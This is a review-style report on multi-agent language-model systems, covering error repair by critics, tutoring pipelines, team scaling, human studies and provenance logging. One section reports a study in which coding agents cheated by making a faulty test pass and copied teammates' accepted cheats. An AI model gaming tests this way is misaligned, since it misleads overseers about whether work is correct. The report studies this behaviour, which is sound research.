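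On this reading, the planners made 377 errors on 2,104 exam answers across the eight line-ups. The executors repaired 101 of these and spoiled 11 right answers, which left 287 errors. The critics repaired 78 and spoiled 19, which left 228, the number implied by the published accuracy scores. Repairs outnumbered spoiled answers by about six to one.

The last two columns of the next table, calculated for this report, show repairs as a share of the wrong answers each agent received and harms as a share of the right ones. The figures for executors are approximate because they assume that each planner made about the same number of errors in all its line-ups.

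| Role and model | Published repair rate | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor: Claude | 10.0% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Executor: Gemini | 1.3% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Executor: GPT-4o | 2.3% | 8% | 1.8% |
| Critic: GPT-4o | 5.2% | 31% | 1.1% |
| Critic: Gemini | 2.7% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Critic: Claude | 3.0% | 24% | 2.2% |

As critic, Gemini repaired a quarter of the errors it received, about the same share as Claude, and turned the fewest right answers into wrong ones. Barrak describes it as a weak corrector, but its published rates are low partly because it had fewer errors to repair. Claude was by far the best executor, but it sometimes came after GPT-4o, whose many errors may have been easy to spot. Gemini never came after GPT-4o when it was the executor. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

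By the break-even formula, a critic with Claude's rates would lower accuracy if more than about 92% of the incoming answers were right. With Gemini's rates, the threshold is about 99%. Both estimates are rough because, as critics, Claude changed only ten right answers to wrong ones and Gemini only two.

All these calculations rely on an answer key. For systems in use, Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or a verifying agent, but attributing failures is much harder without known answers.

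### Checking a tutor's feedback

*When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) measured how a checker affects tutoring. Its 516 test cases are undergraduates' unfinished proofs in propositional logic, which studies how statements joined by words such as "and" and "if" follow from one another. A program had listed every valid derivation, so it could mark any next step a student proposed.

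A simulated student proposed a step, received feedback once and could then revise. The feedback came from one of three pipelines:

- A tutor agent knew the correct next step, but not the rule or the earlier statements that justify it.
- A teacher agent knew the step, the rule and the statements.
- A judge agent had the same information as the teacher. It read the tutor's feedback and improved or replaced it.

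Each of seven models played all the roles, including the student. The researchers estimated the tutor's reliability by measuring how often it worked out which rule led to the correct step. The other columns show the percentage of steps the student got right.

| Model | Tutor named the right rule | Before feedback | After tutor | After teacher | After tutor and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 18 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
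| Mistral Large | 55% | 24 | 38 | 42 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 21 | 43 | 61 | 75 |
| o3 | 60% | 25 | 48 | 61 | 76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 46 | 60 | 64 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 56 | 77 | 84 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 53 | 74 | 79 | 73 |

Yasir and colleagues conclude that checking helps when the tutor's accuracy is below 70%, and lowers scores by four to six points when it is above 85%. Those losses are relative to the teacher, but compared with the tutor, whose feedback the judge was checking, Gemini lost one point and DeepSeek gained three. For the two strongest models, one fully informed teacher did better than a tutor with a judge, but the scores are only weak evidence that checking made good feedback worse.

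The gains for the other five models are more convincing. The judge beat the tutor by 7 to 33 points, partly because it had extra information, and beat the teacher, which had the same information, by 3 to 15 points. The paper's larger figure of 35 points for weak models compares students before and after feedback, so it includes the effect of the tutoring itself.

No model had a tutor accuracy between about 70% and 85%, so the experiment cannot identify the accuracy below which a judge stops being useful. Models that were good tutors were also good students, so it is hard to separate the effect of reliable feedback from that of an able student. No pipeline succeeded on the most complex proofs.

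A student's next answer is also an incomplete measure of feedback, because feedback that gives the answer away can score well. Three experienced instructors who read a small sample of the replies found that the teacher often revealed the step, and that the tutor sometimes approved a correct step that rested on faulty reasoning. With the strong models, they rated the judge's feedback as harder to act on than the tutor's original, which is better evidence that checking can do harm than the students' scores are. When Yasir and colleagues had the judge check the teacher instead, only DeepSeek improved, because a checker cannot take back an answer that the student has already seen.

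### When several agents do better than one

The value of extra agents also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements: independent agents, whose outputs are joined in a final step without being compared; agents coordinated by a central orchestrator that also checks their work; agents that debate as equals until they agree; and a hybrid, in which agents have an orchestrator but can also message each other directly.

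With up to nine models and six benchmarks, this made 260 configurations. All used the same prompts and tools and had matched total reasoning budgets, so each agent in a team had less reasoning budget than an agent working alone. The table shows how success changed relative to the single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
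| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |

Relative changes in success rate ranged from −70.0%, when independent agents lowered success in crafting from 57% to 17%, to +80.8%, when an orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. The average change was −0.3%.

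The traces suggest that the difference depends on whether agents can usefully divide the work. In financial analysis, one agent could study news, another company filings and a third business operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could see, which left little of its budget for the crafting.

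Orchestrators reduced some kinds of error. Agents left out information established earlier at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But the hybrid system had more coordination failures, such as misread messages, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the orchestrator alone.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. It predicts that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better, and stop helping once that agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This prediction held for 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks, though each combination covered only 20 tasks.

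The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, and after adjusting for this, the researchers treat the shrinking benefit as a pattern, not a confirmed effect. The adjusted results clearly support only a different claim, that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. Some results also go against the threshold. Debating agents gained 6% on office tasks, although the single agent scored well above 45%, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, although the single agent scored well below it. The threshold is a good reason to test a single agent first, but it is too uncertain to be the only basis for a design.

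### What the 17-fold figure measures

In the same study, independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53% on average. Kim and colleagues call this ratio the task-level factor and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's often quoted result that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold does not mean that they fail 17 times as often, because even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often as the single agent.

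The 17.2 is a factor that estimates, from the amount of text in the traces, how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The factor was 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 with an orchestrator. The researchers applied a single value for each arrangement to all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.658). It may indicate wasted effort, but it is a poor guide to how many errors reach the user.

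### Compromising with an expert

Agents can also lose a right answer by compromising between right and wrong answers. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four agents with no assigned roles discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. The researchers report that teams of different models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks.

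The "best member" score is what a team would get if, on each question, it chose a member with the right answer whenever there was one. The table compares this ideal with the score of the best single model on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert was | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
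| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams were within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks, and ten behind on MATH-500. When the researchers told the teams which member had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five. So teams used their experts, though less than they could have. In a working system, the expert for each question would rarely be known.

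The evidence of compromise comes from tasks in which agents rank 15 items by usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had the official reasoning, and the others knew that it did. The teams' rankings still had 59% more error than the expert's on the shipwreck task and 82% more on the Moon task, and larger teams did worse. In one discussion, after the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, errors were larger in teams that compromised more (r = 0.55) and smaller in teams that deferred more to the expert (r = −0.44).

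These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small, old models, so the size of the effect may differ in newer or larger ones. The same tendency to compromise limited the damage when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the team. Designers can avoid the compromise by giving the expert agent's proposal priority, provided they know which agent is the expert. In the fractions lesson, the other agents should accept the tutor agent's judgement that two fifths is wrong, though they might negotiate when to correct it.

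### Job titles and procedures

A pipeline with specialised agents also relies on role prompts changing what an agent does. Orogat and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o mini data-analysis problems with either no role or the role of data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. On the four classification tasks, none of the roles changed the F1 score by as much as one point.

Step-by-step instructions from an expert had a much larger effect. Without any job title, they raised the score from 42 to 96 on one task and from 65 to 95 on another, though only from 35 to 37 on a third. Adding a title to the instructions changed the score by at most four points. A tool that described the data raised scores on one task and lowered them on another.

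The test used one small model and measured accuracy. A title such as "motivational coach" could still change an agent's tone. For a tutor agent, though, a procedure such as "ask the learner whether the answer is larger than one half" is likely to have more effect than telling it that it is an expert teacher.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pick up cheating as well as mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

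Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong result, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong value the test expected.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Other models also cheated more after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted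 cheat.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

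Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and the verdict also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, which would account for the strong effect of the label. A cheat also shows agents a method that works, whether it was accepted or rejected. A critic that stops a bad proposal from reaching the user may therefore leave it where other agents can learn from it.

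Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. When a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. In a test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. A note from an honest agent in the record itself made almost no difference.

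The habit lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Passing on only a short summary can therefore make bad habits less likely to carry over, although it may also lose useful information.

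To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent cheated, so the behaviour did not always persist.

The researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results do not show how often such cheating starts in deployed systems, or whether a tutor agent would copy another agent that gave learners the answers to raise their scores.

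They do suggest separating what a pipeline stores from what its agents read. A system could keep rejected proposals in the trace for people to inspect but leave them out of later agents' context. ChatDev already passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop agents from copying it.

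## Studies with people who face several agents

In benchmark experiments, agents mostly write for one another. A person who receives messages directly from several agents has to follow them all and decide which to believe. Studies with people can measure things that studies with simulated learners cannot, such as whether people find a second agent helpful or distracting.

### A tutor and two peers that make mistakes

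Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether adults learn more mathematics from several agents than from one. They used three agents, all running on GPT-5.2:

- Bob, the tutor, gave feedback and hints but did not supply solutions directly.
- Alice, a peer, understood the concepts but often made arithmetic mistakes.
- Charlie, the other peer, calculated accurately but sometimes misunderstood the concepts.

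Each participant worked on two problems at the level of the SAT, a US college admissions test. One type asked for the average speed of a round trip. After answering a problem alone, participants chatted for five minutes with the tutor, the two peers or all three agents. A control group went straight to the next problem without feedback. Everyone then played Tetris for a minute as a distraction and, without help, solved new versions of both problems that had the same structure but different numbers.

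When the tutor was absent, one peer presented its solution, and the other pointed out the mistake and offered an alternative. When the tutor was present, it gave feedback to both the peers and the participant, and answered the participant's questions. The tutor therefore had priority over the peers, which reduced the risk that a participant would leave believing a peer's mistake.

Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and kept the 315 who passed checks of attention and authenticity. The four groups got these shares of the unaided test right:

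| Agents in the lesson | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Two peers | about 48% |
| Tutor | about 59% |
| Tutor and two peers | about 65% |

### What the peers added

Adding the tutor raised scores by about 17 points, both with and without the peers (both p = 0.004). The benefit of the peers is much less certain. Scores were not significantly higher with all three agents than with only the tutor (p = 0.307), or with only the peers than in the control group (p = 0.347).

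The paper emphasises that the group with both the tutor and peers scored highest. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between that group and the tutor-only group, calculated for this report, runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 17. Combining both comparisons gives an estimated effect of 6 points for adding peers, with an interval from −2 to 14, so the peers may have helped, but the experiment does not show that they did.

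Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a plan to use a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. The model did not converge, meaning the software could not find stable estimates, so they used simpler chi-square tests and called the results exploratory.

Judging from the published test values, these tests seem to have counted each person's two answers as independent. This overstates the evidence if people tended to get both right or both wrong. In the extreme case, where everyone did so, the p-value for the tutor against no agents would rise from 0.004 to about 0.04. A better analysis would probably still find an effect of the tutor, although some of it may come from the five extra minutes people spent on each problem.

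Participants' impressions did not always match their scores. Those who had only the peers rated the test easier than the tutor-only and control groups did, even though they got fewer than half the answers right. Watching others make mistakes may have raised their confidence more than their skill. Participants who met agents generally reported more confusion than those who met none.

People rated the tutor highest for competence, warmth, helpfulness and trustworthiness. They rated Alice below Charlie on nearly every quality, although both peers were supposed to make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people spot a wrong sum more easily than a misused concept. If so, an agent that makes small, obvious errors could lose a learner's trust faster than one that makes serious errors that are hard to notice. But participants had read beforehand what kind of mistake each peer made, and each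 kind was always paired with the same name, so the introductions or the names may also have affected the ratings.

An agent's role can change how a lesson feels without measurably changing what people learn. In *Who You Explain To Matters* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people explained supply and demand to an agent that acted as a pupil, a peer or a challenger, or had no special role. Test results did not differ significantly between the groups. People put in the most mental effort with the pupil but felt under high pressure, while the peer held their interest. Each person met only one agent, so the study cannot show how these roles would work together.

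### One writing assistant or two

In their second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had people write a short argumentative essay and a short creative one. Some wrote alone, others had one general assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or ChatGPT running GPT-5.2), and a third group had both models in specialised roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one concentrated on imagination and the other on structure.

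The researchers assigned the models to the roles at random. They told whichever agent responded second to acknowledge and build on the first agent's feedback before commenting on its own speciality, which should make the two sets of comments easier to combine.

The analysis covered 247 of the 419 people recruited. GPT-5.2 graded the essays from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated well with human raters' scores on a sample (0.77 for creative essays and 0.73 for argumentative ones). To measure the variety of ideas, a smaller model extracted three to five key points from each essay. A program then calculated how similar the points were across writers with the same prompt.

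| | Alone | One assistant | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with writing alone | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Both kinds of help improved the essays, with no significant difference between the two kinds (p = 0.363). GPT-5.2 graded the essays and had also helped to write many of them, so its grades may have been biased towards those essays.

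Ideas were more similar among people who wrote with one assistant than among those who wrote alone (p = 0.033). Among people with two specialists, similarity was almost the same as among those who wrote alone. The paper concludes that two specialists preserved more diversity than one assistant, but the direct comparison between those two groups was not significant (p = 0.065), and the differences in similarity were tiny.

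The experiment also can't show that specialisation made the difference, because the two assistants had different roles and also ran on different models. Adding one group with two general assistants and another with a single model in both roles would separate these explanations.

Participants found one assistant more helpful than two, and those with two most often felt overwhelmed or confused. One writer found it "a bit distracting" when suggestions suddenly appeared from one assistant and then the other. However, participants who had used two assistants were more confident about writing alone afterwards than those who had used one.

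### Leaving the conflict to the learner

A system can also show people the agents' conflicting views and let them decide. In *Designing Role-Based AI Chatbot Interactions to Support Deliberative Reasoning*, Smith, Castles and Rosenberg (2026) did this with 24 students in an undergraduate engineering economics course, who worked in pairs. Six pairs considered whether their campus should invest in a microgrid, a local power system, to cope with outages. The other six considered using permeable paving to manage stormwater near a flood-prone area.

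Each pair of students consulted three chatbots, one at a time. One played an engineer, one a community advocate, and one a planner or manager concerned with the budget. The chatbots shared no memory and exchanged no messages, so they did not form a pipeline. The students carried information from one chatbot to the next and reconciled the advice themselves.

Smith and colleagues chose this design because they wanted students to practise weighing competing concerns, and a system that merged the three views would do the weighing for them. The researchers also expected that hearing one view at a time would be less demanding than hearing all three at once. A practical advantage is that a teacher can set up the design with ordinary chatbots and see exactly what role each one has.

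Nine of the 12 teams used more than one chatbot's perspective in their final justification, and eight compared the perspectives explicitly. Seven improved their reasons without changing their decision. Some teams included differing views without reconciling them. Others ranked them, for instance by feasibility or urgency, or combined them in a conditional plan, such as building the project in phases. Ranking resembles a priority rule in a pipeline, except that the students devised the rule during the task.

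The order of the chatbots affected when teams discussed costs. Half the teams started with the engineer, then met the advocate, and ended with the planner or manager. The other half met them in reverse order. All six teams that started with the planner or manager took up constraints such as cost early, and their later questions were often about how to work within them. Teams that met this chatbot last tended to explore the problem more widely before narrowing it down. They were also more likely to combine the chatbots' views, while the other teams were more likely to rank them. The paper does not give matching counts for the two orders, so the size of these differences is unknown.

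The researchers made the planner very assertive in the microgrid case and the advocate urgent and passionate in the paving case. In one exchange, the planner warned that spending on batteries could delay critical repairs, and the student asked whether building in phases would reduce the risk. Smith and colleagues conclude that a strong tone led students to question the chatbots more rather than simply agree with them. However, no team heard the same role argue the same case in a milder tone, so we can't separate the effect of tone from that of the role or the case.

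The study was small, with three teams for each combination of case and order, and the course instructor was one of the two people who coded the results. It shows that students can reconcile several agents' advice, but it did not measure learning or how students would have reasoned with a single chatbot.

Letting learners resolve a conflict between agents makes most sense when several answers are defensible and the learners know enough to compare them. The learner who wrote two fifths could reasonably choose between a hint and a full explanation. But if one agent praised the method and another called it wrong, choosing between them would require knowledge the learner lacks.

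In the opposite design, several agents work together but appear to the user as one. In *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 11 pairs of high-school students who were building computer models of motion. The students liked its questions but were often frustrated that it withheld answers. Because they dealt with only one apparent agent, they didn't have to settle conflicts between agents, but they also couldn't turn to another agent for help.

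### Agents that contradict each other on purpose

Researchers studied disagreement between teaching agents years before language models could serve as the agents, using AutoTutor, a family of tutoring programs with animated characters. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) describe three experiments in which a tutor agent and a peer agent discussed research studies with a student. Many of those studies had flaws, such as an unsuitable control group. The agents gave their opinions and then asked the student to decide.

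The researchers scripted the agents' opinions in advance. In *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, Lehman (2014) explains that both agents could be right, both could be wrong, or only the tutor or only the peer could be right. The contradictions were meant to confuse students and so make them think harder about which opinion was correct.

Students learned substantially more from discussions with contradictions than from those without, but only if the contradictions confused them. This advantage appeared on multiple-choice tests and on tasks where students had to find flaws in new studies. Students who were not confused learned about as much as when both agents agreed and were right.

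*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reports two of the experiments. According to a summary in Mempowered's *Desirable difficulty for effective learning*, they involved 64 and 76 students. The first produced little confusion, so in the second the agents began by agreeing and contradicted each other later.

Students seldom said they were confused, but their answers to questions asked right after a contradiction showed that they were. In a separate set of 28 tutoring sessions, D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit statement of confusion among 1,167 student responses. A motivational agent that waited for learners to say they were confused would therefore miss almost every case.

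Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, replaced the tutor with a second peer to test whether contradictions work when neither agent has more authority. Each of the 32 students took part in all four conditions. The table shows how often they later found the flaw in a similar study, with counts calculated here from the published proportions.

| The peers' opinions | More confused students | Less confused students |
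|---|---|---|
| Both right | 27% (3 of 11) | 57% (12 of 21) |
| Only the female peer right | 65% (11 of 17) | 53% (8 of 15) |
| Only the male peer right | 60% (9 of 15) | 47% (8 of 17) |
| Both wrong | 22% (4 of 18) | 50% (7 of 14) |

Confused students did much better when the peers disagreed than when both were right. Much of that gap comes from the very low score of the 11 students who were confused even though both peers were right. Confused students who had heard a disagreement scored only slightly higher than less confused students whose peers were both right. Across all students, the differences between conditions were not significant. On tests with less similar studies, contradictions did not clearly help even confused students.

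The researchers could control which students heard a contradiction, but not which ones were confused by it. Students who noticed the contradiction may have been paying more attention, which could also explain why they learned more. The experiments with the tutor and peer have the same weakness.

Confusion seems to help only under certain conditions, if it helps at all. Confused students did badly when both peers were wrong, so it may matter that someone gives the right answer. Students also need to resolve their confusion. In D'Mello and Graesser's study of broken devices, students who partly resolved their confusion understood the devices better than those who stayed confused. Confusion that lasts too long can turn into frustration and then boredom, a particular danger for a learner who already thinks fractions are hopeless.

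Lehman tested ways to help confused students and found that they learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept. Lehman also asked 105 undergraduates what would help them most. For confusion, they rated more information highest, at 5.2 out of 6, followed by feedback at 4.9. Encouragement to persist scored 4.6. These ratings favour giving the tutor agent priority when a learner is confused, although students' preferences don't show what would teach them most.

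In these staged disagreements, the agents pointed out that they disagreed and asked the student to choose, and the researchers later corrected any false information. A learner gets none of this help from a badly merged reply that contradicts itself, for example by praising a faulty method and then rejecting it.

### Who said what, and who gets the blame

Labels can show which agent wrote each message, but people may not remember them. Feng (2018), in *The Role of Source Monitoring in Resolving Cognitive Disequilibrium*, tested this with 128 students who read four articles on controversial topics, such as the Syrian refugee crisis. On each page, an animated teacher and an animated student each commented. After reading all the articles, participants saw 64 statements and decided whether the teacher, the student or neither had made each one.

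Participants were right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When an agent had made the statement, they named the correct agent 42% of the time and the wrong one 27% to 29% of the time, and thought the rest were new. When they recognised a statement as an agent's, they therefore named the right agent only about 60% of the time, while guessing between the two would have given 50%.

Memory was slightly worse when the agents had disagreed (48% correct) than when they had agreed (50%), but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Lehman and Graesser cite reading research in which people looked longer at the sources of a text when those sources contradicted each other. Feng found no sign that disagreement between agents helped people remember who had said what.

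The participants did not know they would be tested, and the two agents had different faces. Learners in an ordinary lesson would be in a similar position, so a teacher investigating bad advice should not rely on a learner's memory of which agent gave it.

There is even less evidence about blame. In Kumar and colleagues' essay experiment, one participant complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments". The researchers had instructed it to do that in its role prompt, and they gave Claude the same instruction whenever it played that role. The participant could see the model's name but not its instructions, and so blamed the model for the researchers' choice. This is a single comment, and participants generally rated the two models similarly, but it suggests that labelling agents by role might be fairer than labelling them by model.

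None of these studies showed people the same reply with and without agent labels, or asked whom they held responsible for a mistake in a merged reply. Researchers could plant an error in a merged reply, label the agents for half the readers, and ask all the readers whether they blamed an agent, the merging step or the developers. They could then test whether the labels led people to distrust only the agent that made the error or the whole system.

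## Records that tie each part of an output to an agent

Learners often misremember which agent told them something, so a teacher who wants to trace bad advice needs a stored record. What it must contain depends on what the teacher wants to know. "Which agent is responsible for this sentence?" can be a question about any of four things:

- **Wording:** which agent wrote these words?
- **Source:** which agent supplied the idea?
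- **Decision:** which agent chose to include it?
- **Error:** which agent made the mistake that the sentence repeats?

### Four answers for one sentence

Suppose the learner who wrote two fifths gets this reply: "You know how to add fractions, and this was only a slip. Two fifths is less than the half you started with, so it can't be the answer. Write both fractions in sixths and try again."

Five agents produced the message to the learner. A diagnostic agent wrongly classed the mistake as a slip, even though the learner had used the same faulty method in the three previous sums. The motivational agent read the diagnosis and proposed telling the learner that it was only a slip. The tutor agent proposed the comparison with one half and the hint about sixths. The orchestrator, here a language model, decided to use all three points and put the reassurance first. An editor agent then rewrote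 everything in a consistent style.

| Sentence | Wording | Source | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… only a slip." | Editor | Motivational | Orchestrator | Diagnostic |
| "Two fifths is less than the half …" | Editor | Tutor | Orchestrator | None |
| "Write both fractions in sixths …" | Editor | Tutor | Orchestrator | None |

Each answer requires a different fix. A new prompt for the editor would change only the wording of the false reassurance. A new prompt for the motivational agent might not help either if that agent keeps receiving wrong diagnoses.

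Barrak's blame rule covers only errors, and applying it requires an answer key. A trace can show which agent first called the mistake a slip, but someone still has to judge that the label was wrong.

A person may also make the decision. Alam (2026), in *A Modular Framework for Scalable and Auditable LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describes an assistant that drafts emails about faults in a terminal management system and sends them only after a person approves. A complete record of that system would include the approvals. Alam also observes that in many systems nobody can tell which agent made a decision, what data it used or which tools it called.

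### What the record has to hold

To answer all four questions, the system has to store an entry for every step. Each entry needs the agent's name and role, the model and prompt version, the input, the output, the earlier steps that supplied the input, and any arbitration rule that the step applied. The record for the reply above could look like this, with M1, T1 and T2 as labels for the agents' claims:

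| Step | Agent and role | Model, prompt | Input | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnostic: classifies errors | A, version 4 | Learner's latest message | "Slip" | – |
| 2 | Motivational: encourages | A, version 3 | Latest message, step 1 | M1: it was only a slip | – |
| 3 | Tutor: corrects errors | B, version 7 | Latest message, step 1 | T1: 2/5 is less than 1/2; T2: use sixths | – |
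| 4 | Orchestrator: selects | B, version 2 | Steps 2 and 3 | M1, T1, T2 | Reassure first, then correct |
| 5 | Editor: rewrites | A, version 5 | Step 4 | Three sentences, tagged M1, T1 and T2 | – |

A teacher can trace the first sentence back through M1 to step 2, and from there to step 1, where the word "slip" first appears. The entry for step 1 also suggests why the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnostic agent received only the latest message, so it could not see that the learner had made the same mistake before. The best fix may therefore be to change the handoff rather than any agent's prompt.

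Developers keep changing prompts and models, so without the version numbers, someone investigating last month's reply might test an agent that no longer works the same way.

### Provenance graphs and monitoring logs

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, uses three core classes to describe how a piece of data came about. An entity is data, such as a proposal. An activity is a process, such as a call to a model. An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity, such as a teacher who approves a reply.

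Named links connect the three. In the example, the editor's activity "used" the orchestrator's selection and "generated" the reply, which is "attributed to" the editor. Attribution in this sense identifies the agent responsible for the wording. A reader has to follow the "used" and "generated" links backwards to find the source of an idea.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C PROV standard to AI agents. It records an agent separately from the calls the agent makes to a model. The record of each call includes the prompt, the model and its settings, and the response, which is attributed to the agent. The same graph includes ordinary computing steps, so users can trace which data led to an agent's decision and which later outputs that decision affected.

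The test case was a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible control settings, a program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake could spread through a print of thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer could trace a bad layer back to earlier prompts, scores and choices.

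Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries but did not measure how often they lead to the right cause. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version of their software captures prompts but stores only an identifier and a name for each agent. PROV has no core class for arbitration rules, but a developer could store a rule as an entity that the orchestrator's step used.

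*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source software-monitoring project that sets common formats for logs. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span", and the conventions specify the fields that a span for an AI agent should have, including the agent's identifier, name, description and version, the conversation, and the model.

Separate fields record the model requested and the model that responded, because the two can differ. A request for "gpt-4" might go to "gpt-4-0613", and a developer who wants to repeat the step needs the exact version. Even with that version, the output may differ, because reusing the same random seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

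A trace includes the agent's instructions and the messages sent to it only if that option is turned on. Without them, a trace could show that the tutor agent ran and how much text it read and wrote, but not what it read. Leaving out the messages protects learners' privacy but makes it impossible to answer questions about source and error from the trace.

A span's "parent" is the operation that started it, which may not be where its content came from. If the orchestrator starts the other four agents, all four have the same parent, so the parent records don't show that the editor's first sentence came from the motivational agent. Developers could record this with OpenTelemetry's links between spans. They would have to record the arbitration rule in a custom field, because the standard fields describe a call to an agent, not a choice between proposals.

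The field names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Monitoring products can require more than the conventions do. Honeycomb requires an agent name and a conversation identifier on every span, and tells developers to give each agent a unique name because two tutor agents with different prompts could otherwise look like one.

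### Choosing, joining or rewriting

How much of an output can be traced to individual agents depends on how the system makes its final text. If it chooses one agent's proposal and sends it unchanged, the reply has a single writer, so the record needs only a link to that proposal. A program can confirm the link by checking that the proposal and the reply are identical.

A system that joins proposals from several agents can label each part with the name of the agent that wrote it, but the parts may repeat or contradict each other. Labels can also mislead readers about who wrote the text. In ES-LLMs, for example, the agent badges name rule-based components, although one language model words every reply.

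Rewriting everything in one voice can remove repetition and contradiction, but it makes the editor the writer of every sentence. The sources then disappear unless an identifier travels with each claim. A system could keep them in four steps:

1. It gives each claim an identifier, such as M1, before the editor sees it.
2. The editor marks each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.
3. A program checks that every identifier exists and that no selected claim is missing.
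4. The system stores the marked version and removes the identifiers from the learner's copy.

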